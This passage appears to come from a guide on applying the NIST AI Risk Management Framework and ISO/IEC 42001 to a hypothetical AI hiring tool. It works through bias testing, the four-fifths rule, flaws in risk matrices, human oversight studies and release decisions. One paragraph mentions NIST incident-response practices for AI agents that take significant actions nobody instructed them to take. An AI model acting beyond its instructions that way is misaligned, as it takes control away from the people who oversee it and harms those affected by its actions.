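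Manage 4.3 does more than most of the framework for people who never chose to use the system. Under this item, the organisation communicates incidents and errors to those involved with the system, "including affected communities". If an update to the hiring tool wrongly rejected 300 applicants, a company that followed this item would tell them, or at least make sure the employers did.

### One fault, followed through all four functions

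Suppose someone at the software company worries that the hiring tool undervalues foreign degrees. Under Govern, the company has already put a manager in charge of handling scoring errors and given staff and outsiders a way to report concerns, so the worry reaches that manager instead of getting lost in a chat thread.

Under Map, the team finds that 97% of the CVs in the training data list only domestic degrees and records this as a knowledge limit. It also notes who could be affected, mainly immigrants, and estimates from customers' records that they make up about a tenth of applicants.

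Under Measure, the team makes 400 pairs of CVs. The two CVs in each pair are identical except that one has a degree from Manchester and the other an equivalent degree from Manila. In 48 pairs (12%), only the CV with the Manchester degree makes the shortlist. The company's limit for scoring errors is 2%.

Under Manage, the company holds back the release. It adds a table of equivalent foreign degrees and repeats the test, and the number falls to 6 pairs, or 1.5 in 100. The company then releases the tool, tells employers about the remaining errors and gives applicants a way to appeal. Three months later, most of the appeals come from people with foreign professional licences, which the new table does not cover, so the team returns to Map to consider this new fault.

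A careful engineer would have thought of most of this without the framework. The benefit of using it is that each step has an owner and a record, and that the appeals reach someone who can use them.

### Risk tolerance and when to stop

The company set the limit of 2 in 100 itself because the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Where no law or industry guideline sets one, NIST asks organisations to define a "reasonable" tolerance but does not explain what would make it reasonable. It expects tolerances to change as systems, policies and norms do. It also acknowledges that where people cannot yet agree on how to specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not be readily applicable.

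NIST comes closest to setting a limit when it advises organisations to stop development and deployment if the risk is unacceptable, which includes cases of severe harm and catastrophic risk. It says they should stop "in a safe manner". Stopping can also do harm. For example, a hospital that relies on software to spot sepsis could miss cases if it switched the software off before nurses were ready to take over the checks.

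This is firmer on stopping than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but the organisation still decides whether its case qualifies. One lost interview is probably not a "severe harm", but thousands across many employers might be, and a provider with a large contract at stake has a reason to conclude that they are not. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives. It also cautions against trying to remove all risk, since this can waste resources needed for more serious risks.

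### The Playbook and the Generative AI Profile

The Core describes outcomes but mostly leaves out how to achieve them. NIST's companion website, the AI RMF Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory, drawn from industry practice and research. NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. It accepts comments on the Playbook at any time and reviews them twice a year.

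A profile adapts the framework to one technology, sector or use. On 26 July 2024 NIST released the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, for systems that produce text, images, code and other content. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Five of them are mainly about what a system produces:

- information or capabilities that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
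- confabulation, meaning false statements that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- threats to information integrity, such as large-scale disinformation

The other seven are data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias and homogenisation, information security, intellectual property, "human-AI configuration" (for example, people relying on a system too much), and "value chain and component integration", which covers problems with parts from other companies.

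For each subcategory it covers, the profile suggests actions and links them to these risks. Under Measure 2.5, which covers validity and reliability, one action linked to confabulation is to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during later monitoring. If the hiring tool gained a feature that writes a short summary of each applicant, the provider could adapt this action by checking a sample of summaries line by line against the CVs. A summary that wrongly credits an applicant with a nursing licence could harm the applicant, the employer and eventually a patient.

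### What NIST has done since

NIST's newer documents refer to "SI", for "super intelligence", but the AI Risk Management Framework is still listed under its old name on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which now carries the new term. President Trump signed an order in September 2026 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies have applied the order unevenly, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

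NIST has begun work on more profiles. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile to guide critical infrastructure operators who use AI. NIST also released a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025, but National Law Review describes it as aligned with a different NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework.

Much of the other new work deals with agents. In February 2026 NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which Schlenoff divides into three pillars: helping industry write standards, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. A related project deals with how computer systems can identify an agent and determine what it may do. For example, if an agent emails rejections for a recruiter, the employer's system should be able to confirm that the recruiter authorized it to do so. NIST's concept paper drew more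 than 600 emails, and respondents wanted the project to build on existing protocols. Schlenoff reported that there were no consensus standards for agents as of mid-2026.

Since then, AI agents have begun to cause incidents that NIST barely anticipated in its 2023 framework. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, set out ten voluntary practices for organisations whose agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. In *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people and said it plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. NIST (2026) is also accepting comments on a draft guide to attacks on agents until 18 December.

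NIST is also working on how to test AI, which was a weak point of the original framework. In 2023 NIST described a lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure risk. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a service that grades models with data reserved for the purpose. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to build tests around their own aims. This method could help the hiring company more than the work on agents would, because a general test of a language model is unlikely to show how the tool treats a degree from Manila. In November NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is roughly how much access to AI changes what people can do.

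### The revision of the framework

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes a revised version of the framework as "in progress", but NIST does not appear to have published a new text or a draft by early December 2026. Saxton's cross-reference, *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), last checked on 10 November, still uses the original 72 items. Slow progress is common for the Action Plan. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (Wilson Center, 2026) counted only 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations as completed by late August, and another 54 as partly implemented.

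The order would most affect the framework's provisions on diversity, equity and inclusion, which are named in the heading of Govern 3. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team should inform decisions about risk, and under Map 1.2, the people who establish a system's context should reflect "demographic diversity". The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the four functions or the seven characteristics. The closest item on climate is Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. Misinformation is a subject of the Generative AI Profile, which is not named in the order.

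The administration bases its case on free speech and neutrality. According to the Action Plan, government policy should not interfere with free expression, and the AI that the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". This argument has some merit, because what counts as misinformation is often disputed, and a government agency that encourages companies to suppress it may end up discouraging lawful opinions. A voluntary framework also needs users of all political views, because a company that sees Govern 3 as partisan might ignore the other 70 subcategories too.

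NIST had a practical reason for wanting diverse teams. It argued that they share ideas and assumptions more openly and so have more chances to notice problems. For example, a team in which nobody has ever used a screen reader may not think to test a hiring tool with one. The argument is plausible, but the passage cites no study to support it. The diversity it describes includes disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics, and few people would object to some forms of it, such as having a nurse help test a tool that ranks nurses.

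Another objection is that companies have less reason to build their procedures around the framework if its contents change with each administration. Many organisations helped to write it, and some US statutes name it. The administration could answer that the original text was political too, so leaving it unchanged would not be neutral.

How much harm the revision does will depend on the drafting. NIST could rename Govern 3 and describe the team in terms of experience and expertise with little loss. Deleting the whole category would be a mistake because it would also remove Govern 3.2, which covers who does what when people oversee AI systems and is unrelated to the make-up of the workforce. Removing the fairness tests in Measure 2.11 would be worse, at least for anyone applying for a job through a hiring tool, and the order's wording does not require it. Discrimination law would still apply,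 and organisations following Govern 1.1 would still need to understand and manage their legal duties.

### The framework beside ISO/IEC 42001

The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 on NIST's website has only limited official status. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* credits it to Microsoft, which worked from the final draft of the ISO standard. A match in the crosswalk means only that two passages deal with the same subject. For example, the crosswalk pairs Govern 1.3, a single sentence, with three ISO clauses that together require a full process for assessing and treating risk.

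alexandracar, in *NIST AI RMF vs ISO/IEC 42001 Crosswalk*, a practitioner's comparison, finds that ISO demands more documents and review cycles and has less on culture and context. The two texts largely bear this out. In the table, the first three rows use the matches in the NIST-hosted crosswalk and the fourth uses alexandracar's. The others come from comparing the two documents directly.

| Subject | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | Which asks for more |
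|---|---|---|---|
| Matching effort to risk tolerance | Govern 1.3 | 6.1.1–6.1.3 | ISO, which requires risk criteria and a repeatable process |
| Setting up the risk process | Govern 1.4 | 6.1.2, 6.1.3, 8.3 | ISO on records, such as the statement of applicability; NIST on making policies transparent |
| Reviewing risks | Govern 1.5 | 8.2–8.4 | ISO, which requires new assessments at planned intervals and a record of the results |
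| Roles and leadership | Govern 2 | 5.1, 5.3 | About equal, though NIST also wants training for partners |
| Testing the AI system | Measure 2 | A.6.2 | NIST, which covers each characteristic of trustworthy AI |
| Appeals by affected people | Measure 3.3, Manage 4.1 | A.8 (information and reporting) | NIST, which includes a way to appeal against outcomes |
| Stopping a system | Manage 1.1, 2.4 | 6.1.3 (risk treatment) | NIST, which calls for an explicit decision to proceed and a means of switching off |
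| Internal audit and management review | Measure 1.3, in part | 9.2, 9.3 | ISO, which requires both |

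## How would a provider identify and assess the harms of a high-risk system?

A provider has to find out whom its system could harm, how often and how badly. The software company can do this for its hiring tool with one set of records, because ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework overlap on most of the steps. All the test results and sums of money below are invented.

### From intended use to possible harms

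The company starts by describing the tool's intended use (ISO clause 6.1.4, NIST Map 1.1). It writes that the tool scores applications against a job description and shortlists everyone above a cut-off score, and that a recruiter then decides whom on the shortlist to interview. "Supports recruitment" would be too vague, because it would cover almost anything a customer did with the scores.

Clause 6.1.4 also covers foreseeable misuse, and NIST expects the Map function to help organisations anticipate risks from unintended uses. An employer might use the tool to score its current staff and choose whom to make redundant, or reuse last year's scores for a different post. The company's support staff may well hear of such plans before its engineers do, because customers ask them for help.

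The company next identifies the people affected (clauses 4.2 and 6.1.4, Map 5.1). Applicants are the obvious group, but a bad ranking of nurses can also leave a ward short of staff. The company needs to name particular groups of applicants at this stage, because it can later compare only groups for which somebody has kept records. An employer may well know how many women applied, but probably not how many applicants had taken a career break.

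The company then looks for sources of risk, using Annex C of the ISO standard as a starting point and NIST's Map 4.1 for components from other firms. If the tool scored one group too low, the cause could be training data that reflected employers' past choices or an outside language model that misread an unfamiliar CV layout, and each cause would need a different test.

Finally, the company writes down each possible harm as a sequence of events (clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.4, Map 5.1). For example, the training data contain few CVs from group B, so the tool scores qualified people in B too low. As a result, they miss interviews, and some stay out of work for longer. An entry that just reads "bias" would give a tester nothing to check. The company can check the first two steps with its own data, but probably not the last, because it doesn't know what happens to people after an employer rejects them.

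Some of this work may already be done. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk (*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, 2026), and that assessment could supply much of the list of people and data.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The company tests the entry about group B first because it considers this its most significant risk (Measure 1.1). It runs 10,000 past applications through the tool in conditions close to real use (Measure 2.3) and documents the fairness results (Measure 2.11). The matching ISO control is A.6.2.4, on verification and validation.

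| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Advanced by the tool | 1,800 (30%) | 840 (21%) |
| Qualified applicants | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Qualified but rejected | 400 (20% of the qualified) | 420 (35% of the qualified) |

Group B's selection rate is 0.70 of group A's (21% divided by 30%). In the United States, that ratio would fail the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). Group B would need a rate of 24% to meet the rule, which means selecting 120 more people from the group. An employer can still use a procedure with an adverse impact after validating it, which roughly means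 showing that it measures something the job needs. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing requirements on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI.

The rule is easy to calculate but unreliable for small groups. If 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but one more woman advancing would close the gap. Under the Guidelines, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A difference that passes the rule can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

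The ratio can also hide a big difference in rejection rates when most people are accepted. If a tool rejected 2% of one group and 20% of another, people in the second group would be ten times as likely to be rejected. The tool would still pass, because the second group's acceptance rate of 80% is more than four-fifths of the first group's 98%.

Pooling applicants for different jobs can produce a gap between groups even if the tool treats them identically in each job. Suppose the 10,000 people had applied for two jobs, and the tool advanced 10% of applicants for one and 50% for the other, regardless of group. If group A split evenly between the jobs while 2,900 people in group B chose the job with the 10% rate, the tool would advance 1,800 people from A and 840 from B, a ratio of 0.70. The Guidelines apply the test to the selection process for a job, so the company should repeat the calculation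 for each job. Assume that it does and the gap remains.

The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but do not apply to employers' duties under the federal age discrimination act or the Rehabilitation Act's rules on disability. The company can still calculate the same ratio for applicants over 55, though the result has no official standing.

Even for race and sex, the rule may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), published by the US Justice Department in June, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its rules. The EEOC planned to withdraw the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November, according to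 National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the Guidelines, still allows claims over unequal results.

The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the analysis itself, because it brings race into the review of nearly every hiring practice. That is a real drawback, but a company that never compared groups could not discover that its tool was turning away qualified people from one of them. The Office also accepts in its opinion that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination.

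### Errors among qualified applicants

Selection rates count everyone who applied, including people who could not do the job. To see how the tool treats qualified applicants, the company asks a panel of experienced recruiters to read all 10,000 applications without seeing the tool's scores. At three minutes each, this takes 500 hours. The panel finds 3,200 applicants qualified.

The tool wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified people in group A and 35% of those in group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in who was sampled, is about 12 to 18 points. In group B, 420 qualified people lost their place, 180 more than would have at group A's error rate. Reading only a tenth of the applications would have saved 450 hours but widened the interval to roughly 5 to 25 points.

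Differences in qualifications explain only part of the low selection ratio. A tool that made no mistakes would advance 33% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. The real tool also advances 5% of the unqualified people in group A (200 people) and 2% of those in group B (60 people), so it favours group A both in whom it wrongly advances and in whom it wrongly rejects.

The selection ratio shows whether the tool advances the groups at similar rates, and the error rates show whether it advances the qualified people. The company could fix either one without changing the other. If it advanced 130 more people from group B, all of them unqualified, the ratio would rise to 0.81 and pass the four-fifths rule, but the tool would still reject 35% of the qualified people in B. A tool that made no errors would still fail the rule if only 800 people in B were qualified.

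Error rates concern the people with the strongest complaint, but they are a reliable measure only if the job requirements are fair. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion recounts *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the employer required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. If Duke Power had counted only people who met those requirements as "qualified", its error rate could have been zero for every group, while its selection rates would still have shown the disparity.

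### Who decides which applicants are "qualified"?

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework assigns this decision to anyone. In practice, several people share it. The employer writes the job requirements, the panel interprets them, and the company's engineers turn the panel's answers into labels. The closest provision is NIST's Map 2.3, which calls for documentation of "construct validation", a check that a test measures what it is meant to.

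Under the Guidelines, an employer can show that scores predict job performance, that the test contains a representative part of the work (such as a dosage calculation for nurses), or that it measures a characteristic important to the job. Only people who got the job have a performance record, so data on whether scores predict performance would leave out the 420 rejected people in group B.

The EEOC also warns that evidence good enough for a pass/fail test may not be good enough for ranking. For example, the company might show that nearly everyone above the hiring tool's cut-off can do the job without showing that the applicant in 5th place is any better than the one in 25th.

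The Office of Legal Counsel considers the Guidelines' demands excessive. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that predicts performance, and argues that an employer need only show a rational link to a valid business purpose. A small provider could reasonably want a shorter list too, but it still needs some evidence for its labels, because they can change the result more than sampling error does. Suppose the panel overlooked 300 qualified people in group B whom the tool also rejected. The error rate for B would then be 720 out of 1,500, or 48%. If instead the panel wrongly labeled 200 of the 420 rejected people as qualified, the rate would be 220 out of 1,000, or 22%, and the gap would almost disappear.

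The interval of 12 to 18 points does not account for either mistake. A sensible precaution is to have a separate panel judge a sample of the same applications and report how often its judgments differ from the original ones. Measure 1.3, on independent assessment, would support this.

### Scoring by likelihood and severity

The company now has to rate the risk to compare it with its criteria and with other risks (clause 6.1.2, Map 5.1). A common method is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. A risk matrix is a grid that shows the result for each combination, usually in green, yellow and red.

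Each score covers a range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), for example, uses likelihood levels that are each ten times the one below, and the top level runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1. On that scale, error rates of 20% and 35% get the same rating, so the difference between the groups that the company spent 500 hours finding would not appear in the scores.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, called this problem "range compression" and analysed the mathematics behind it. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. It can also rate the smaller risk higher.

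That could happen with two other faults in the hiring tool. Suppose likelihood level 3 covers 0.1% to 1% of applicants and level 4 covers 1% to 10%. Severity level 3 covers losses of $100 to $1,000, and level 5 covers losses above $10,000.

| Fault | People affected per 10,000 | Loss to each | Total loss | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late scores make people miss interviews | 900 | $900 | $810,000 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
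| The tool mixes up two people's records | 11 | $11,000 | $121,000 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

The matrix ranks the mixed-up records above the late scores, although the late scores cost applicants almost seven times as much in total. That order depends on where the levels happen to begin and end. If the larger loss were $9,900 instead of $11,000, the two faults would tie. The company could reasonably decide that a few large losses are worse than many small ones, but nobody there made that decision.

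A real military standard produces the same kind of error. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox and colleagues in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The standard classifies both leaks as frequent but an ounce as negligible, so the leak that loses five times as much fuel gets the lower rating.

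Krisper also objects to multiplying the scores, because they are ranks and multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. If each level on both scales is ten times the one below it, a risk scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity has about the same expected loss as one scored 3 and 3, but the products are 5 and 9. This makes rare disasters look less important than moderate, fairly common problems. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when the frequent risks are mild and the rare ones severe, a pattern that is probably common in hiring.

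People also misread matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which a matrix was not always better than a short text. On harder questions comparing flood risks, members of the public got 7 of 18 right with one kind of matrix and 11 with another, according to *The Risk Matrix*, the Winton Centre's leaflet on the research. It helped to number the levels in proportion to the risks, for example 1, 5, 25 and 125 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

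Julian Talbot (2018), replying to Cox, defends risk matrices because they keep a workshop on track and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* accepts matrices that assessors design for a particular job and apply consistently and openly. Cox asks for caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind the scores, while Krisper would replace matrices with estimates of ranges and probabilities.

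Krisper's advice suits the group B risk, because the company has measured it. For a risk with no data, such as an employer misusing old scores, a made-up probability would be no more accurate than the word "unlikely", and a matrix is a tolerable way to sort such risks for discussion. The company should still explain each score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises an AI developer for using a formula that rates hazards from 1 to 64 without making clear how the developer reaches the component scores. The formula also gives a lower score to hazards that are easy to detect. Krisper questions this practice in engineering, since being easy to detect does not make a hazard less severe.

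### One line of the risk register

A risk register is a list of an organisation's risks, with the evidence and rating for each. The line for group B might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Qualified applicants in group B miss the shortlist |
| Use | Scoring applications for recruiters, who rarely read those below the cut-off |
| Suspected cause | Too few CVs from group B in the training data (not yet confirmed) |
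| Harm | Loss of an interview, and possibly of months of pay |
| Evidence | Wrongly rejected: 35% of qualified people in B and 20% in A. Gap: 15 points (12 to 18), or 180 people. Selection ratio: 0.70 |
| Weakness in the evidence | One panel decided who was qualified |
| Likelihood | 5 out of 5 (more than 1 in 10) |
| Severity | 4 out of 5, because many employers use the tool and one person may lose several interviews |
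| Rating | 20 out of 25 |
| Compared with the criteria | Unacceptable: 26 lost places per 100 qualified applicants across both groups, against a limit of 2 |
| Not measured | Distress, and people who stop applying |
| Owner | Head of product |

The tool fails the company's criteria. It wrongly rejects 820 of the 3,200 qualified applicants, about thirteen times the company's limit of 2 in 100, so it would fail even if both groups had the same error rate. If the company believes no screening method could meet that limit, it could test this by having recruiters screen the same applications at their normal speed without the tool. The limit also applies only to all qualified applicants combined, so the company has no criterion yet for the gap between groups.

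### Harms that resist numbers

Some harms to applicants are hard to measure. A 58-year-old man who gets his fortieth automatic rejection may feel humiliated, or conclude that he is unemployable and stop looking. The company's data would show only that he had stopped applying, just as if he had found a job. Under Measure 1.1, the company documents such a risk as unmeasured.

A provider can still rank such harms. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes ordered levels such as minor, moderate and severe, because it may not be meaningful to put a number on the "distance" between psychological, financial and physical harms. Ranking requires only a judgement that one harm is worse than another. But it can't be used to determine whether 180 lost interviews matter more than 20 people giving up the search for work. For that comparison, a few sentences on how long each harm lasts and whether it is reversible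 would help managers more than a score.

The people affected are often the best source for those sentences. NIST provides for feedback from outside the team in Govern 5.1 and Map 5.2. Measure 1.3 calls for consulting affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates a lot of risk could decide that it doesn't need to ask anyone. The company could also meet clause 4.2 of the ISO standard, on interested parties, without speaking to any applicants.

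For the hiring tool, the company could pay a dozen recent applicants, including several from group B, to see how the tool scores their own CVs. An applicant might point out that the tool treats three short contracts with the same hospital as three failed jobs. Twelve people are too few to show how common that fault is, so the company would then have to test for it. The applicants can help most before the panel begins work, while the company can still change its definition of "qualified". Asking them to comment on a finished report would cost less but be much less useful.

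### Research on impact assessments

Researchers have studied how companies do this work mostly by talking to the people who do it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies that involved practitioners through methods such as interviews, surveys and workshops. It found signs of progress alongside persistent problems.

Some newer studies are experiments on impact assessments. In *Privy* (2025), 24 AI practitioners who were not privacy experts wrote privacy impact assessments for two product ideas, half of them using a language-model tool and half using a template. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which method produced them. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card with a full report by asking people to write emails recommending or rejecting an AI system. Two of its authors rated the emails and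 agreed 85% of the time.

These two experiments are useful tests of whether a document is well written or easy to use. They do not show that a better document reduces harm, because neither measured what happened to people after a company released a system.

Consistency between assessors also matters, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process that can produce consistent results. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for governing AI in virtual-reality psychotherapy, uses 1-to-5 ratings and acknowledges that two reviewers may disagree because it does not define each point on the scale. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), five experts rated the benefits, risks and mitigations that came out of 15 workshops. Their overall agreement was 0.71, where 1 means that everyone ranks the items in the same order. This suggests that experts can broadly agree on which risks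 to treat first. It is weaker support for comparing a score with a fixed limit, because two people can rank ten risks identically while one scores them all a point higher.

The researchers chose those experts from people who used AI at least three times a week and worked in law or AI engineering. They may be good at judging whether a harm is technically possible, but they are less likely to know what it is like to depend on the outcome. Five of them could agree closely on a severity score that most rejected applicants would think far too low.

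## How would a provider reduce those harms and decide whether to release?

A provider can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it (which NIST calls "transferring") or accept it. For the group B risk in the hiring tool, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | What the company could do | Annex A control | NIST subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Remove the cut-off score, so that the tool rejects nobody | Requirements and specification (A.6.2.2) | Manage 1.1 |
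| Reduce | Retrain the model on more CVs from group B and change the cut-off | Data quality (A.7.4), verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Manage 1.3 |
| Share | Agree with the language model's supplier who fixes misread CVs and who pays for them | Allocating responsibilities (A.10.2) | Manage 3.1 |
| Accept | Release the tool with the remaining gap, and record it | Information for users (A.8.2) | Manage 1.4 |

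Sharing moves the cost from one company to another, but a nurse who misses an interview is no better off.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists 2,206 proposed measures for reducing risk, drawn from 47 documents. It doesn't record which measures organisations use or how well they work, so the company has to test its own.

### Retraining the tool

The company starts with the design. It obtains 4,000 more CVs from group B and pays recruiters to label them, which takes 200 hours at three minutes per CV. Retraining cuts wrongful rejections in group B from 35% to 27%, but raises them in group A from 20% to 23%. The company then lowers the cut-off, which brings the rates down to 23% in group B and 20% in group A. It uses one cut-off for everyone because Title VII forbids employers to set different cut-offs by race or sex.

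| Per 10,000 applications | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people rejected, group A | 400 (20%) | 400 (20%) |
| Qualified people rejected, group B | 420 (35%) | 276 (23%) |
| Excess in group B over group A's rate | 180 people | 36 people |
| Unqualified people advanced | 260 | 516 |
| Selection ratio | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Applications left for recruiters to read | 2,640 | 3,040 |

The remaining gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 6, so the true gap could be almost zero or twice as large as measured. The company ran both tests on the same 10,000 applications. This makes the results easy to compare, but it makes the new version look better than it is if engineers used those results to adjust it. A test on new applications would provide better evidence.

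The change also creates ongoing work for recruiters. They have 400 more applications to read, which takes 20 hours, and 256 of those come from unqualified people. A busy recruiter with a longer shortlist may read each application less carefully.

Group A also faces a less obvious risk. Its error rate is the same as before, but the 400 people wrongly rejected are not all the same people. Suppose the new version rejects 60 qualified people whom the old one advanced, and advances 60 others whom the old one rejected. The average error rate would not show this change, so the company should check what the 60 newly rejected people have in common and add any pattern to its risk register.

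### Why a warning or a human check usually does less

A new design affects every application, but a warning works only if the recruiter reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it. Human review helps only with the applications that a person sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, makes this point about human oversight generally, although it did not test any reviewers. The applicants with the strongest complaint are below the hiring tool's cut-off, where recruiters rarely look.

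Suppose the company had left the tool unchanged and asked recruiters to read a random tenth of the rejected applications, which is 736 applications or about 37 hours of work. The sample would contain about 42 of the 420 qualified people in group B, and if recruiters recognised four out of five, they would rescue 34, compared with 144 under the new design. To rescue 144, they would have to read 43% of all rejections, which would take 158 hours, compared with 20 for the new design. That much reading would also rescue about 137 people in group A, whom the new design does not help, so an employer with enough staff has a good reason to use both the new design and random review.

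*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) compared a warning with a change of design fairly directly. In its experiment, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some had advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, and were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that bias, and the other AI turned it into a bias against women.

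The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, and it was less accurate (0.845 against 0.913 for hiring). Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, but this modest influence was enough to change who was selected.

### Do human reviewers catch a tool's errors?

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger effect. In the study, 528 people in the United States had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two candidates were white, two were from one other racial group, and those four were about equally qualified. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose the two groups at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices.

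An important limit of the study is that the four candidates were equally good, so no single choice was a mistake and following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Recruiters might resist more if the AI rejected a plainly better candidate. But real recruiters also see one shortlist at a time, and a bias that shows up only over hundreds of choices is hard to notice in any one of them.

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from real recruiters. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) measured the selection ratio of women to men across 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from the AI's list, and 0.85 once recruiters had added people from their own searches. For recruiters who ignored the AI, it was 0.81.

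Recruiters chose when to use the AI, so some of the difference may come from the kind of vacancy. The ratio also covers everyone with a CV online, whether or not they could do the job. Still, the recruiters corrected part of the bias, and they could find people the AI had left out, which users of the hiring tool usually don't do.

Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) reports that stricter settings left fewer false matches but made the remaining ones harder to spot, though untrained people still caught about 80% of them at the strictest setting. The same could happen with the retrained hiring tool if retraining has fixed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones.

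*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people corrected an AI's suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort. An employer that wants recruiters to overrule the tool should therefore make overruling it as quick as agreeing. The employer could also have recruiters judge a sample of applications before they see the scores. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most studies of oversight use artificial tasks, so there is little evidence of how well these measures work in ordinary offices.

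### Who accepts the remaining risk?

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the managers who approve the residual risk to be independent of sales. At the software company, the head of product owns the group B risk and is also responsible for revenue, so someone else, such as the chief executive, should approve the residual risk.

Annex B, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full, suggests setting release criteria in advance, such as required tests, user trials and approvals. The chief executive should see the new test results, the second panel's check on who counts as qualified, the list of new risks and the monitoring plan.

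The company still can't release the tool under its own criteria. The tool wrongly rejects 676 of the 3,200 qualified applicants, or about 21 in 100, and the limit is 2 in 100. When a system misses its criteria, Annex B advises the organisation to reconsider the intended use, the performance requirements and how it handles the effects on people, so the company is permitted to loosen the limit.

It may even be the right one. When recruiters screen the same applications at their normal speed without the tool, they wrongly reject 24% of the qualified people in group A and 25% in group B, so a limit of 2 in 100 was probably never realistic for anyone. But a limit that moves after every failed test can't prevent a release, so the company should fix the new one before testing again on fresh applications.

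### Two providers with the same results

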